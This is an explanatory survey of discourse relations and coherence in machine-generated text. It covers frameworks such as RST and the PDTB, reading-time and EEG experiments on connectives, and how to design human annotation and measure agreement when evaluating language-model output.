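# Discourse relations as a measure of coherence in machine-generated text

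## Discourse relations and what makes a text coherent

A discourse relation is a link of meaning between two stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or sequence in time. Linguists also call it a coherence relation or a rhetorical relation. Researchers who wanted computers to interpret stories and conversation began studying these relations systematically in the late 1970s. Several rival theories have emerged since, and annotators have labelled the relations by hand in large collections of text. Discourse relations matter for machine-generated text because a program can get every sentence right and still put the sentences together badly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Which course?*, an account of a university course on discourse and text generation, that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often struggle with logical flow despite their surface fluency.

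A text is coherent when a reader can connect its parts into one intelligible whole. A single wrong word can make it incoherent. *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2* (Ko and Li, 2020), a study of an early OpenAI language model, begins with the sentence "Jazz is good, but my favorite is country music". "But" fits because the two clauses contrast. Replacing it with "because" leaves both clauses grammatical, but the sentence no longer makes sense, since a taste for country music is no reason for jazz to be good.

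The fault can also lie in the clauses. Li and colleagues pair the sentence "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because the councilmen feared violence" with a version in which the demonstrators feared violence. Both versions use "because", but only the councilmen's fear gives an obvious reason for the refusal. In these cases, readers judge how well the connecting word fits the content on either side of it.

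### Cohesion, shared entities and relations

Cohesion is more superficial than coherence and consists of the visible ties between sentences, such as repeated words, pronouns and connecting words. The textbook chapter *Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with a passage whose sentences are linked by words for parts of a house: chimney, garret, closet, window. A program can count these ties without understanding the passage. They usually accompany coherence but don't guarantee it. The misplaced "because" in the jazz sentence, for example, is a cohesive tie.

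The standard demonstration comes from the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs, who in 1979 gave the example "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." "He" clearly refers to John, but the reader can't see why the second sentence follows the first. If it said instead that he had to attend a conference, it would explain the trip. Jurafsky and Martin add that readers try to connect the original sentences anyway, and may start to wonder whether France has run out of spinach. That effort suggests that people expect a connection and look for one. It also means that the same two sentences could be coherent to someone who had heard about a shortage.

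Keeping to the same people and things does help a text hang together, and a separate line of research, called entity-based coherence, studies this. Its most influential account is Centering Theory, in which a passage is more coherent when successive sentences keep the same entity in focus. The entity grid, a later computer model, records which entities appear in which sentences. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the failure this approach is meant to catch with a passage that jumps from John to Jenny to a piano shop to a living room and back. Hobbs's spinach example passes this test despite seeming incoherent, since John is the subject of both sentences. Conversely, "It rained all night. The match is off" mentions no person or thing twice but is easy to follow.

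So a text can have either kind of coherence without the other, though the two also interact. In *Coherence and coreference*, Hobbs (1979) defined relations by the inferences a reader can draw from each stretch of text. He observed that a passage would often satisfy one of his definitions if two noun phrases referred to the same thing. The reader then assumes that they do. On this account, looking for a relation helps the reader work out what a pronoun refers to.

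### Relations with and without a connective

A connective is a word or phrase that signals a discourse relation. *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation* (Prasad, Webber and Joshi, 2014) sorts English connectives into four grammatical classes: subordinating conjunctions ("because", "although"), coordinating conjunctions ("and", "but"), prepositional phrases ("as a result") and adverbs ("then", "however"). It leaves out the "well" or "now" that opens a new topic, because these words don't relate two particular stretches of text. The same word can also have different uses. "Since" may signal a time or a cause, and "so" signals no relation at all in "so short".

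A connective signals an explicit discourse relation, while readers have to infer an implicit one. *DiscoExplorer* (Zeldes, 2026) gives an example with one of each: "Kim left when Jin arrived. Jin is upset now." The word "when" signals a relation of time, but the reader has to infer why Jin is upset. Readers can also infer an order of events that differs from the order of the sentences. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work the pair "Max fell. John pushed him" and "John pushed Max. He fell". In both, readers typically understand that the push came first and caused the fall.

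An elementary discourse unit (EDU) is the smallest stretch of text that a discourse relation can connect. It is roughly a clause, so it is often shorter than a sentence. For example, "The match is off because it rained all night" is one sentence with two EDUs.

Five relations come up constantly, under varying names:

- Cause: "The road closed because a tree had fallen across it."
- Contrast: "The north road closed; the south road stayed open."
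- Concession: "Although the road had closed, the bus arrived on time."
- Temporal sequence: "A crew cleared the tree, then reopened the road."
- Elaboration, where one stretch gives more detail about the other: "The tree was enormous. Its trunk measured two metres across."

Contrast and concession are easy to confuse. A contrast only marks a difference between two things, whereas a concession needs an expectation that fails, such as the expectation that a closed road will delay a bus. The Cognitive approach to Coherence Relations, a psycholinguistic theory, therefore classifies concession as a causal relation with its polarity reversed. Ko and Li call the jazz sentence a contrast, but a reader who expects praise of jazz to lead to naming it as the favourite could reasonably read it as a concession.

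### Two frameworks applied to one text

Two frameworks supply most of the annotated English text in this field, and a short example shows how differently they work:

> Marta closed her bakery in March. The oven had broken. She applied for a loan, but the bank refused. It is the only bank in the valley.

That is four sentences and five EDUs, since the third sentence divides at "but".

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson published in the 1980s, joins all the units of a text into one tree. An annotator links neighbouring units with labelled relations, then links the resulting groups in the same way until the tree covers the whole text. In most relations, one side is the nucleus, the part more central to the writer's purpose, and the other is a satellite that supports it. Some relations, such as list and sequence, join nuclei of equal rank.

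Here the sentence about the only bank in the valley elaborates on the refusal, and the loan application is a concession attached to that pair. This group forms a sequence with the broken oven, because the oven broke and then the attempt to pay for another one failed. The whole sequence is a satellite giving the cause of the closure, and the first sentence is the nucleus of the entire text. Removing the satellites leaves "Marta closed her bakery in March", which is a fair one-line summary. Early research on automatic summarising relied on this property.

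The Penn Discourse Treebank, or PDTB, is a corpus of annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles and the framework used to annotate them. The framework does not combine discourse relations into a tree for the whole text. Prasad and colleagues report that annotators first looked for connectives, then marked the two spans each one relates and the sense in which it relates them. Where two adjacent sentences had no connective between them, the annotators tried to insert one that would leave the meaning unchanged, then labelled the relation it expressed. The labels fall into four top-level classes. Contingency covers causes and conditions, Comparison covers contrast and concession, Temporal covers order and simultaneity, and Expansion covers additions, restatements and examples.

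Sometimes the PDTB annotators could not insert a connective between two sentences. If the second sentence merely said more about something in the first, they recorded an entity relation. If they saw no relation at all, they recorded "NoRel". Strictly applied, this procedure gives the example of John and his spinach an entity relation rather than "NoRel", because both sentences mention John. An entity label by itself is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

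One plausible analysis of the bakery text in each framework looks like this:

| Stretches of text | RST | PDTB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure and broken oven | No separate link; the oven is part of a larger satellite | Implicit "because": Contingency |
| Closure and everything after it | Cause; the closure is the nucleus | No label |
| Broken oven and loan application | Sequence, between the oven and the whole loan episode | Implicit "so": Contingency |
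| Application and refusal | Concession; the refusal is the nucleus | Explicit "but": Comparison |
| Refusal and only bank in the valley | Elaboration; the refusal is the nucleus | Entity relation |

The PDTB column never connects the bank's refusal with the closure, although the refusal is why a broken oven ended the business. The two events are in sentences that are not adjacent, and annotators looked for implicit relations only between adjacent sentences. The RST tree does connect them, but RST annotators have to decide which part of a text matters most at every level, and Zeldes and colleagues note that the higher levels are harder to annotate. These levels are also harder for the programs that imitate annotators. The simpler PDTB procedure has made large corpora possible in Chinese, Turkish, Portuguese and Italian, among other languages.

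The choice of framework also affects how often English writers are measured as signaling their relations. The 2008 version of the PDTB contains over 18,000 explicit relations and over 16,000 implicit ones, so more than half are explicit. In RST annotation of articles from the same newspaper, Zeldes and colleagues found connectives on only about a fifth of the relations. Much of the gap arises because RST annotators label every join in the text, including those inside sentences, whereas the PDTB annotators started from the connectives and at first hardly looked for implicit relations within a sentence. A later version of the PDTB added about 13,000 relations, and according to LDC, the consortium that distributes it, some 10,000 of them hold within one sentence.

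Readers still have clues to an implicit relation. Zeldes and colleagues also annotated signals such as question marks, verb forms, repeated words and infinitives in GUM, a corpus of English in twelve spoken and written genres. They found at least one signal for 63 per cent of the relations. An earlier count for newspaper text reached 92.7 per cent, but it used a much looser criterion for which word pairs belong together. Zeldes also finds that concessions in the PDTB mostly have a connective, while causes more often lack one.

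### When a tree is too little

In a tree, each unit has one place and each join has one label, but ordinary text does not always fit this structure. A clause that opens with "but then" signals both a concession and a step in time, and an RST annotator has to pick one. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), which Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides set out in 2003, allows more than one relation between the same units. In "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", they find both a narration and a contrast between the two sentences. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) describes an SDRT analysis as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that never loop back. It credits SDRT with more rigorous definitions than RST has and with handling conversations among several people. Florian Wolf and Edward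 Gibson argued in 2005 for a different kind of graph, in which links may cross and one unit may depend on several others, because they had found both patterns in news text.

Zeldes and colleagues kept the RST tree and added links for relations it had left out, but only where a connective or an unmistakable grammatical pattern signalled them. The added links made up 3.37 per cent of all relations in GUM, but over 14 per cent of the relations labelled as results and over 10 per cent of the concessions. The true shares of relations that the tree misses are probably higher, because the rule excluded any without a clear signal.

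### What the theories disagree about

RST and the PDTB differ on whether every unit in a coherent text must relate to another. An RST tree, by definition, connects every unit. PDTB annotators could record that no relation held, and they did so in 254 of the 22,141 places (1.15 per cent) where they looked for a relation without a connective. In a biomedical corpus whose annotators could search beyond the neighbouring sentence, the figure was 0.9 per cent, so a few of the PDTB sentences may have been related to text further away.

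The entity relations matter more here, because there are 5,210 of them, nearly a quarter of those places. Whether these sentences count as related depends on whether "says more about the same thing" is a discourse relation. RST annotators would typically label it elaboration. In GUM, elaborations and the loose "joint" class of lists, sequences and other coordinate structures account for nearly half of all relations. Labels this broad make it easy to connect everything, so a complete tree is only weak evidence that a text is coherent. But if such links don't count as relations, a measure that treated every missing relation as a fault would lower the score of good newspaper prose.

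A deeper disagreement is over whether relations belong to the text or to the representation a reader builds of it. SDRT, which defines relations within a formal logic, comes closest to treating them as part of what the sentences mean, and the PDTB at least anchors them to words that appear in the text or could be inserted. The Cognitive approach to Coherence Relations places them in the reader's representation and treats connectives as instructions for building it. RST is in between, since its labels depend on the effect the writer seems to intend. In *Why Is Discourse Coherent?*, Hobbs also derived classes of relations from what a speaker must do to communicate, such as conveying the message and tying it to the goals of the conversation.

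An example from Jurafsky and Martin suggests that discourse relations depend on the reader: "Kevin must be here. His car is parked outside." The car is evidence that Kevin is here, not the cause of his being here, and the relation is hard to describe without mentioning a reader who might doubt the claim. Agreement among annotators also supports this view. Two people working on GUM agreed closely about which words were connectives, with a score of 92 out of 100. Zeldes and colleagues cite a figure of about 57 for RST annotators joining the same stretches of text under the same label. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but connectives are evidently much easier to agree on than relations. Still, readers do not invent relations at will, or the jazz sentence with "because" would trouble nobody. A workable compromise for evaluating generated text is to call a relation valid when readers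 agree that it holds between the two stretches it is said to connect. How far readers build such links as they read is a question for experiments.

Theorists have no agreed list of discourse relations because they define relations differently, whether by the writer's intention, the available connectives, logical consequences or a few mental distinctions. They also want different amounts of detail. The largest RST corpus of newspaper text uses 78 relations and GUM uses 32, while the PDTB of 2008 divides its four classes into 16 types and 23 subtypes. The cognitive approach uses five two-way distinctions rather than a basic list, such as causal or additive and positive or negative, and combines them to produce the familiar relations. Questions Under Discussion, another framework that Li and colleagues teach, connects sentences through the questions they answer.

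Researchers who need to pool data have tried to reconcile the lists. The organisers of DISRPT, a recurring competition in discourse analysis, supplied a common set of 17 labels for 38 corpora in 16 languages, which *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used to train a classifier. Such conversions lose distinctions. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) maps 17 RST relations to 9 PDTB relations and merges contrast and antithesis, which GUM's annotators separate. Labels also differ between RST corpora. *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (2025) counts 96 distinct combinations of label and nucleus position across 19 corpora, some of which group contrast with concession as "adversative" while others separate them. Ten contrasts and ten concessions in a story can therefore be counted as twenty instances of one relation or ten each of two, so comparing how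 often two writers, human or machine, use a relation is valid only if the same inventory was applied to both.

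## What reading experiments show about discourse relations

If readers build discourse relations as they read, a relation that is hard to build should have measurable effects, such as slower reading, poorer memory or a different brain response. Psychologists have looked for these effects since the late 1970s. The results matter for judging generated text because anyone who scores a text on its relations assumes that readers notice when one fails.

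### Measuring what readers do

In self-paced reading, the simplest method, a sentence appears on a screen one piece at a time. The participant presses a key to replace each piece with the next, and the computer records how long each piece stayed up. Longer times suggest harder processing. The timed piece needs the same words in every condition, so experimenters change only what comes before it. The main drawback, according to the textbook chapter *Processing and Understanding Discourse Relations and Connectives*, is that participants can't look back as they would on a page. Eye-tracking avoids this by using a camera to follow the reader's gaze over a normally printed text, recording rereading as well as the first pass.

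Electrodes on the scalp record timing more finely, and two responses recur in this research. The N400 is a negative-going wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is usually larger when the reader didn't expect the word. The P600 is a later, positive wave that researchers associate with repairing a misread sentence structure and with updating the reader's picture of the situation. Any unexpected word can produce an N400, so it is evidence about a discourse relation only when the experiment's design rules out other sources of surprise.

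Other tests are given after reading. Participants may write down everything they remember (free recall), supply a missing sentence from a cue (cued recall), decide whether a word or statement appeared in the text, or answer comprehension questions. These tests measure what readers retain from a text, and their results often disagree with the reading times.

### Causal links

In 1984 Keenan, Baillet and Brown gave people pairs of sentences in which the second was always "The next day his body was covered with bruises." In the pair with the strongest causal link, the first sentence said that Joey's big brother had punched him again and again. In a weaker one Joey had fallen off his bike while racing down a hill, and in the weakest he had gone to a neighbour's house to play. People took steadily longer to read the sentence about bruises as the causal link weakened, according to *Causal inference*,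 a review by Wei and Knoeferle (2023).

Unlike reading speed, recall was best for the moderately related pairs and worse for both the obvious and the remote ones. The usual explanation is that a reader has to work out how a bike ride led to bruises, and the extra work leaves more to remember. Readers don't have to work out how a punch caused them, and a visit to a neighbour offers little basis for inferring a cause. The text people read fastest was not the one they remembered best, so a metric based on reading time would rank the three Joey texts differently from one based on recall.

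The materials also have a weakness. "Punched" and "bruises" are closely associated, and part of the speed-up may come from that association, which is closer to cohesion than to a discourse relation. Sanders and Noordman (2000) avoided this problem by keeping the timed sentence the same and changing its role in the text. The sentence said that work on a subway in the centre of Veendam, a Dutch town, would begin the following year. In one version, the preceding text described accidents involving pedestrians, so the subway was the solution to a problem. In the other, it was one more item in a list of building works. People read the sentence faster when it presented a solution, and they remembered it better, both when checking statements immediately afterwards and in free recall.

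The Cognitive approach to Coherence Relations treats causal relations as more complex than lists, which might have made them slower to read. Ted Sanders later proposed that readers assume a causal link by default and settle for a weaker relation only when they can't find one. Murray (1997), in *Connectives and narrative text*, found some independent support for this. He asked 44 students to write a sensible next sentence after lines such as "Ronny cleaned up the house for his girlfriend's visit." When he didn't give them a connective to begin with, 47 per cent of their sentences stated a result or conclusion, 28 per cent added related information, and 25 per cent gave a contrast or something unexpected.

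Some causal relations are harder to read than others, though. Traxler, Bybee and Pickering (1997) tracked readers' eyes over two sentences that ended "because she won first prize at the art show". In the first, the prize was the cause of Heidi's pride and happiness, while in the second it was the writer's evidence that she could imagine and create things. Readers slowed down at "first prize" in the second sentence. Starting that sentence with "Eugene thinks that", which marks it as an opinion, removed the delay, although later studies have not always found that such a phrase helps.

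### What a connective adds

Millis and Just (1994) presented pairs of clauses with and without a connective. Readers who had seen the connective decided faster whether a given word had appeared, and they answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately. Sanders and Noordman found that a connective sped up reading of both solutions and lists. It did not affect free recall, and it had only a marginal effect on how fast readers checked statements, and only for solutions. They concluded that connectives help readers connect the parts of a text but have no lasting effect on the understanding that results.

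That conclusion holds better for recall than for understanding. Degand, Lefèvre and Bestgen (1999) asked short-answer questions about whole texts, with and without their causal connectives. Readers scored higher with the connectives, even on questions about parts of the text that contained no causal relation. But according to *Processing and Understanding Discourse Relations and Connectives*, connectives help people who know little about a subject more than people who know a lot. Kamalski, Sanders and Lentz (2008) found that well-informed readers understood informative texts less well with connectives, perhaps because having to work out the links themselves made them read more deeply.

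Researchers have also disagreed about when a connective affects reading. Millis and Just proposed that a reader who meets one sets the first clause aside and joins the two clauses at the end of the second. The eye-tracking result for Heidi's prize is evidence against a purely late process, since the delay came before the end of the sentence. Cozijn, Noordman and Vonk found that "because" speeds up reading at the start of the second clause, where the reader learns how the clauses fit together, and slows it down at the end. The slowdown suggests that readers check the stated link against their knowledge of the world.

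Xiang and Kuperberg (2015) showed that readers combine content and connective when they predict what comes next. Participants read that Elizabeth had either failed or aced a history exam, followed by "Even so, she went home and celebrated wildly." Ordinarily a good result explains a celebration. After "even so", however, the N400 was smaller when she had failed, which indicates that the connective had already reversed what readers expected. This happened both when participants were judging coherence and when they were only reading. There was also a sustained negative shift in brain activity at the end of the sentence, a sign that the reversal took effort. Researchers have since tested the effect of connectives on language models as well as on people, in work such as *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans*. A program that evaluates coherence therefore can't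 judge "she celebrated" only by how well it goes with exams and high marks, but must also take account of the connective.

### Wrong connectives

Murray's main experiments tested what happens when the connective contradicts the content. He wrote 30 sets of sentence pairs. Each set kept the same second sentence but varied the first to make the relation additive, causal or adversative (contrast or concession). He then inserted a connective that signals a different relation. For example, "However, he arranged for flyers to be made" followed a sentence saying that Manny wanted publicity for a garage sale. Forty-five students read the pairs at their own pace, and another 45 rated from 1 to 5 how sensibly the second sentence followed the first. The table gives the mean reading time for the second sentence and the mean rating.

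| Actual relation | No connective | Wrong additive ("moreover") | Wrong causal ("so") | Wrong adversative ("however") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 1,918 ms; 3.53 | – | 2,029 ms; 3.41 | 2,225 ms; 2.99 |
| Causal | 1,946 ms; 4.32 | 2,128 ms; 4.03 | – | 2,468 ms; 3.37 |
| Adversative | 2,215 ms; 2.53 | 2,402 ms; 2.53 | 2,446 ms; 2.48 | – |

All types of wrong connective slowed reading, although the effect of the causal ones fell just short of statistical significance. Wrong adversatives slowed it most, adding over half a second to the reading time for causal pairs. They also clearly lowered the ratings, whereas wrong causal connectives hardly changed them. In a surprise memory test, students recalled the gist of roughly half the sentences regardless of the connective.

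Murray proposed that the pattern arises because readers expect continuity, with each event following on from the last. Connectives such as "so" and "moreover" therefore add little to what readers already assume, while "however" signals a break, so an incorrect "however" is more disruptive than an incorrect "so" or "moreover". His earlier work fits this account. Correct adversative connectives cut reading time for the second sentence from 2,253 to 2,080 milliseconds, but correct additive and causal connectives did not reduce it.

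Without a connective, the adversative pairs (bottom row of the table) scored only 2.53, not far above the 2.01 that the same students gave to deliberate nonsense. In an earlier check, raters had accepted these pairs as sensible when they included the right connective. Leaving out "however" seems to have been enough to make a reasonable pair look close to incoherent. The earlier raters used a different scale, so the comparison is loose, but the drop is large.

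In *How Robust Is Discourse Processing for Native Readers?*, Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2022) ran a similar test in French and got a seemingly different result. Their sentences included "Nadia loves all furry animals so she has always had a cat" and "Nadia is afraid of furry animals but she has always had a cat". They made the incorrect versions by swapping "donc" (so) and "mais" (but). In the first experiment, 120 native speakers read 40 of these sentences, each split into seven pieces, mixed with 48 unrelated ones. After each sentence, they judged whether a statement such as "Nadia has a dog" was true or false.

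Readers noticed both wrong connectives and slowed down from the sixth piece onwards, two pieces after the connective. The two words had different effects only when people judged the statement. A wrong "donc" made them about 15 per cent slower than a correct one, while a wrong "mais" made no reliable difference. Two further experiments tested rarer connectives, including "ainsi" (thus) and "néanmoins" (nevertheless), on new groups of 128 and 114 people. The slowdown began one piece later, at the end of the sentence, and again only the wrong causal connectives delayed the answers.

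Wetzel and colleagues offer two explanations. If readers expect causes by default, they may see the causal link between loving animals and having a cat, and override the misleading "mais". Or they may repair the sentence. "Nadia loves all furry animals but she has always had a cat" makes sense if it means she has had only a cat, when such an animal lover might have had several. The version with "donc" is harder to repair, because the reader has to invent a reason why someone afraid of furry animals would get one, such as wanting to overcome her anxiety. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the items with causal links were also the ones that were easy to repair.

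*Implicit Causality and Pronoun Resolution in Intersubjective Discourse Relations* reports other evidence of repair. In a Chinese experiment, people read that Ahui has a talent for languages but doesn't like learning to drive. They had trouble at "drive", but by the next phrase they were reading as fast as they did when the sentence ended with learning English. The researchers suggest that readers had adopted the speaker's point of view and accepted that there must be some contrast.

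### Conflicting results

Murray found that a wrong "however" disrupts reading more than a wrong "so", while Wetzel and colleagues found the reverse for the French "mais" ("but") and "donc" ("so"). Much of this conflict comes from their different baselines. Murray compared each wrong connective with no connective between the same two sentences. The French study compared a wrong "mais" with a correct one, so the first clauses differed and the correct version was a concession. People read concessions slowly even when the connective is correct, which made the effect of a wrong "mais" look smaller.

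The French estimates also allow a comparison in which the clauses stay the same and only the connective changes. A wrong "mais" then delays answers by roughly 5 per cent and a wrong "donc" by roughly 7 per cent. Nobody has tested whether those two figures differ reliably, but they are much closer together than 0 and 15. Murray's table also has a baseline problem, because his adversative pairs were already slow without their connective. His results do establish that "however" disrupts more than the other wrong choices between sentences that are additively or causally related. This may be partly because the other choices are less inaccurate. "Moreover" between a cause and its effect, for instance, is a poor choice but doesn't contradict anything.

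A second apparent conflict concerns specific connectives such as "but" and "because". *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (Li, Allein and colleagues, 2023), a chapter on language-processing systems, contrasts Murray's finding that adversatives disrupt reading most with the finding in *The influence of connectives on young readers' processing and comprehension of text* (Cain and Nash, 2011) that specific connectives speed it up. The two findings are compatible because the adversatives that disrupted Murray's readers were in the wrong place. Cain and Nash timed 91 children aged eight and ten as they read three-sentence stories in which the middle sentence had the right connective, a wrong one, or "and". For adversative relations, the ten-year-olds took 110 milliseconds per character with the right connective, 130 with "and" and 147 with the wrong one. The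 order was the same for temporal and causal relations. Specific connectives therefore speed up reading when they fit and slow it down when they don't, while "and" slows readers because they have to work out the relation themselves.

Studies disagree about whether correct causal connectives help readers. They did in the studies by Millis and Just, Sanders and Noordman, and Cain and Nash, but not in Murray's. His readers were adults, and his causal set included "consequently" and "thus" as well as "so", which may matter because rarer connectives take longer to have an effect. He left out "because", which he expected to be more useful than "so" because it puts the effect before the cause. The effect may also depend on the language. Blumenthal-Dramé (2021) found that causal connectives sped up German readers but not English ones, while concessive connectives helped readers of both languages more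 than causal ones did. Another comparison of the two languages found no such difference.

### Criteria for judging a text

The best-supported criterion is that a relation should be valid. Text is harder to read when its content gives little basis for a link or contradicts the link that a connective signals. The bruises experiment suggests that validity is a matter of degree, so yes-or-no judgments may lose information.

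Agreement on the exact label is a less reliable standard. When Murray asked students to continue from a causal connective, his coders classed only 46 per cent of the students' sentences as causal and 33 per cent as additive. The coders agreed on 82 per cent of cases before discussion. Other studies report closer matches, and Scholman and Laparle (2025), in *Can gestures speak louder than words?*, cite figures of 82 per cent across ten connectives and 93 per cent for "but" and "although". A generated sentence could still relate sensibly to the one before it without receiving the expected label, so an evaluator should check whether some suitable relation holds before asking which it is.

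A misleading connective should also count against a text, usually more than a missing one. In Murray's additive and causal pairs, readers did better with nothing between the sentences than with "however". Scattering connectives through generated text to make it sound logical is therefore risky, and a metric that simply counted connectives would reward it. But in the adversative pairs, a missing connective was as bad for the ratings as a wrong one.

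The value of a connective therefore depends on the relation. A missing "because" will often do no harm, since readers look for causes anyway, but a missing "although" can leave them with two statements that seem to clash. Other signals can sometimes mark the relation instead. Crible, Wetzel and Zufferey (2021), in *Lexical and Structural Cues to Discourse Processing in First and Second Language*, studied contrasts such as one person wanting a career in science and another wanting a career in literature. Their first experiment tested 80 native speakers of French and 80 English-speaking learners. Repeating the wording of the first sentence in the second helped both groups, and was a more prominent cue for the learners. A metric should check for such parallels before it penalises a contrast for having no connective.

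The choice between similar connectives also affects how coherent a text seems. Asr and Demberg (2020) found that people rated contrasts as more coherent with "but" than with "although", which matches how often writers use each word for a contrast. But using "although" for a contrast seems to be a small fault of style, and the evidence gives no reason to treat it as seriously as a false "because".

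### From readers to metrics

Reading time is not a measure of quality. Concessions take longer to read than causes, and claims backed by evidence take longer than plain physical explanations, so a metric based on speed would rate a simple story above a good argument. It would also give "nevertheless" a lower score because the word is rare. These problems rule out reading time as a score, but they don't undermine the criteria, which rest on comparisons between versions of the same passage. For example, a false "however" is worse than no connective, whether or not the passage is easy to read.

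Ratings only partly support the criteria. Wrong adversative connectives slowed Murray's readers and lowered their ratings. Wrong causal connectives slowed them slightly but barely changed the ratings, so some disturbances in reading are too slight for people to call faults. An evaluator who wants to know about quality still has to ask people to judge the text.

Readers repair some incoherence unaided, and this problem is harder to deal with. About 90 per cent of the true-or-false answers in the French experiments were correct, so most people had grasped the facts even after reading a wrong connective. Cain and Nash found that children accepted between 31 and 57 per cent of the stories containing a wrong connective, depending on their age and the relation. Some of the children may have repaired the stories, and others may not have noticed the error. A judge who repairs a text while reading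 it will likewise rate it too highly.

Researchers can partly address this by asking people about a particular relation instead of the whole text, and having them say what the connection is. Someone who replies that Nadia has had *only* a cat shows where they repaired the text. The French sentences also show that repair slows reading, even where the answers came at normal speed. But the experiments don't establish how much repair is too much. Writers routinely leave things for readers to work out, and the middling version of the bruises story was the most memorable because it did so. The line between a rewarding inference and a fault depends on the kind of text and its audience.

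Laboratory items are also short, often two clauses written for the experiment, with a single fault in a known place. Studies of longer texts partly answer this objection. Researchers who rewrote passages from real textbooks to make the local links clearer found that students understood them better, and Degand, Lefèvre and Bestgen found that connectives benefited readers of whole texts. *Causal reasoning in the comprehension of simple narrative texts* analysed free recall of eight complete stories. Three variables together accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in what people remembered. One was the number of causal connections that a reader could make while holding a limited amount in memory, and another was the number of connections through shared reference, so the 31 per cent can't be attributed to discourse relations alone.

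These studies suggest that local relations still matter in a text of realistic length, but they don't show how faults add up. Two wrong connectives on a page might be twice as bad as one, or the second might make the reader distrust everything after it. Experiments on sentence pairs also don't test relations between distant passages, such as an ending that doesn't follow from the opening. Stories containing a planted contradiction cover longer distances, but the fault in them is usually a conflict of facts rather than a wrong relation. The weight a metric gives each relation in a whole text therefore has to be based on people's judgements of whole texts, not on reading times for single sentences.

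## Asking people to judge the relations in generated text

A reading experiment tests faults that the experimenter planted, but nobody knows in advance where the faults in generated text are. An evaluator therefore needs a task that reveals them. Two studies of early models used very different tasks. Ko and Li hid the connective in single sentences generated by GPT-2 and asked people to fill it in. In *A Novel Corpus of Discourse Structure in Humans and Computers*, Hemmatian, Feucht and colleagues (2021) asked trained assistants to label the relations in whole documents, some written by people and the rest generated by either GPT-3 or Grover, a version of GPT-2 adapted to write news articles.

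### Designing the task

The evaluator starts by choosing a set of relations. The PDTB scheme has 36 labels, and *Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) notes that untrained annotators struggle to choose among many relations or connectives. Ko and Li used only the four top-level PDTB classes and represented each by a group of everyday words, so annotators could pick a relation without knowing its name. The contingency group, for instance, was "because", "therefore", "if", "so" and "since".

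Such a coarse set misses some errors. "The match is off so it rained all night" reverses cause and effect, but it would pass because "so" and "because" belong to the same group. "Before" and "after" also share a group. A study that tests the direction of a cause or the order of events needs to split these groups into separate options.

If the evaluator measures only the share of relations that are valid, the score favours programs that make few risky claims, since a program that hardly ever states a cause will rarely state a false one. Hemmatian and colleagues therefore also counted the relations of each type and measured how much text they spanned. Span matters because a document whose relations only join neighbouring clauses may read well line by line but lack an overall argument.

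To measure a relation's span, annotators have to judge where the relation begins. In *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026), annotators of Czech text had to find the clause that a connective refers back to. They could also answer that it was further back in the text or that they couldn't find one.

Annotators who see the connective may accept it too easily, or repair the sentence as the French readers did with Nadia's cat. Masking prevents this by replacing the connective with a blank. Annotators choose the connective that fits best, and the evaluator checks whether the program's connective signals the same relation.

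Masking has a drawback, though, because readers often can't guess the relation without the connective. "She sold the car because her sister moved to Leeds" is a reasonable sentence, and a reader will assume that the sister used to need lifts. With the connective hidden, many people would probably choose "when" or "and", and the sentence would count as an error. Murray's adversative pairs, which seemed close to nonsense without their "however", suggest that the problem is worst for concessions. Masking also can't test implicit relations, which have no connective to hide. An evaluator with enough money could mask first, then show people the full sentence and ask what the connection is.

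Annotators can also express the relation as a question and its answer, as in *QADiscourse* (2020). For "John missed the bus. He was late to work", the annotator might ask why John was late and answer that he missed the bus. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compared this method with inserting connectives. The two methods gave similar results, but each was biased towards certain relations, because some relations are hard to express as a question and others have no natural connective.

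Annotators also need enough surrounding text. The Czech annotators saw three earlier sentences and marked how much they relied on the context before the pair. Recording this is useful for generated text, where a sentence may seem unconnected only because the evaluator removed the text it connects to.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Evaluators can't tell from one person's judgement whether a relation is invalid or the person was careless, so they collect judgements from several people and measure agreement. Raw agreement is a poor measure when one answer is very common. If nine relations in ten are "and", two people who always answer "and" without reading will agree every time.

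Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its formula is

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed among the annotators and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all their answers among the sentences at random. For unordered labels such as relations, both are simply the share of pairs of answers that differ. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

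Suppose three people each fill the gap in four sentences:

| Sentence | Answers | Pairs that differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | and, and, and | 0 of 3 |
| B | and, and, but | 2 of 3 |
| C | because, because, because | 0 of 3 |
| D | but, but, and | 2 of 3 |

Four of the 12 pairs differ, so D<sub>o</sub> is 0.33. Six of the 12 answers are "and", three are "but" and three are "because". Of the 66 possible pairs of these answers, 45 differ, so D<sub>e</sub> is 0.68. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.33/0.68, or about 0.51.

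Ko and Li found chance-corrected agreement of 0.508 for one of their two sets of sentences, and Hemmatian and colleagues report 0.45 to 0.52. Many fields would consider this weak, but it is normal for relations that annotators have to infer. *Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation* cites kappas, which correct for chance in a similar way, of 0.58 and 0.47 between experts, and 0.55 between experts and the combined answers of crowdworkers. *BeDiscovER* (2025), a benchmark that pools many discourse corpora, lists agreement on relation labels from 0.31 to above 0.9, so agreement evidently depends heavily on the framework, the labels and the kind of text.

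### When more than one relation holds

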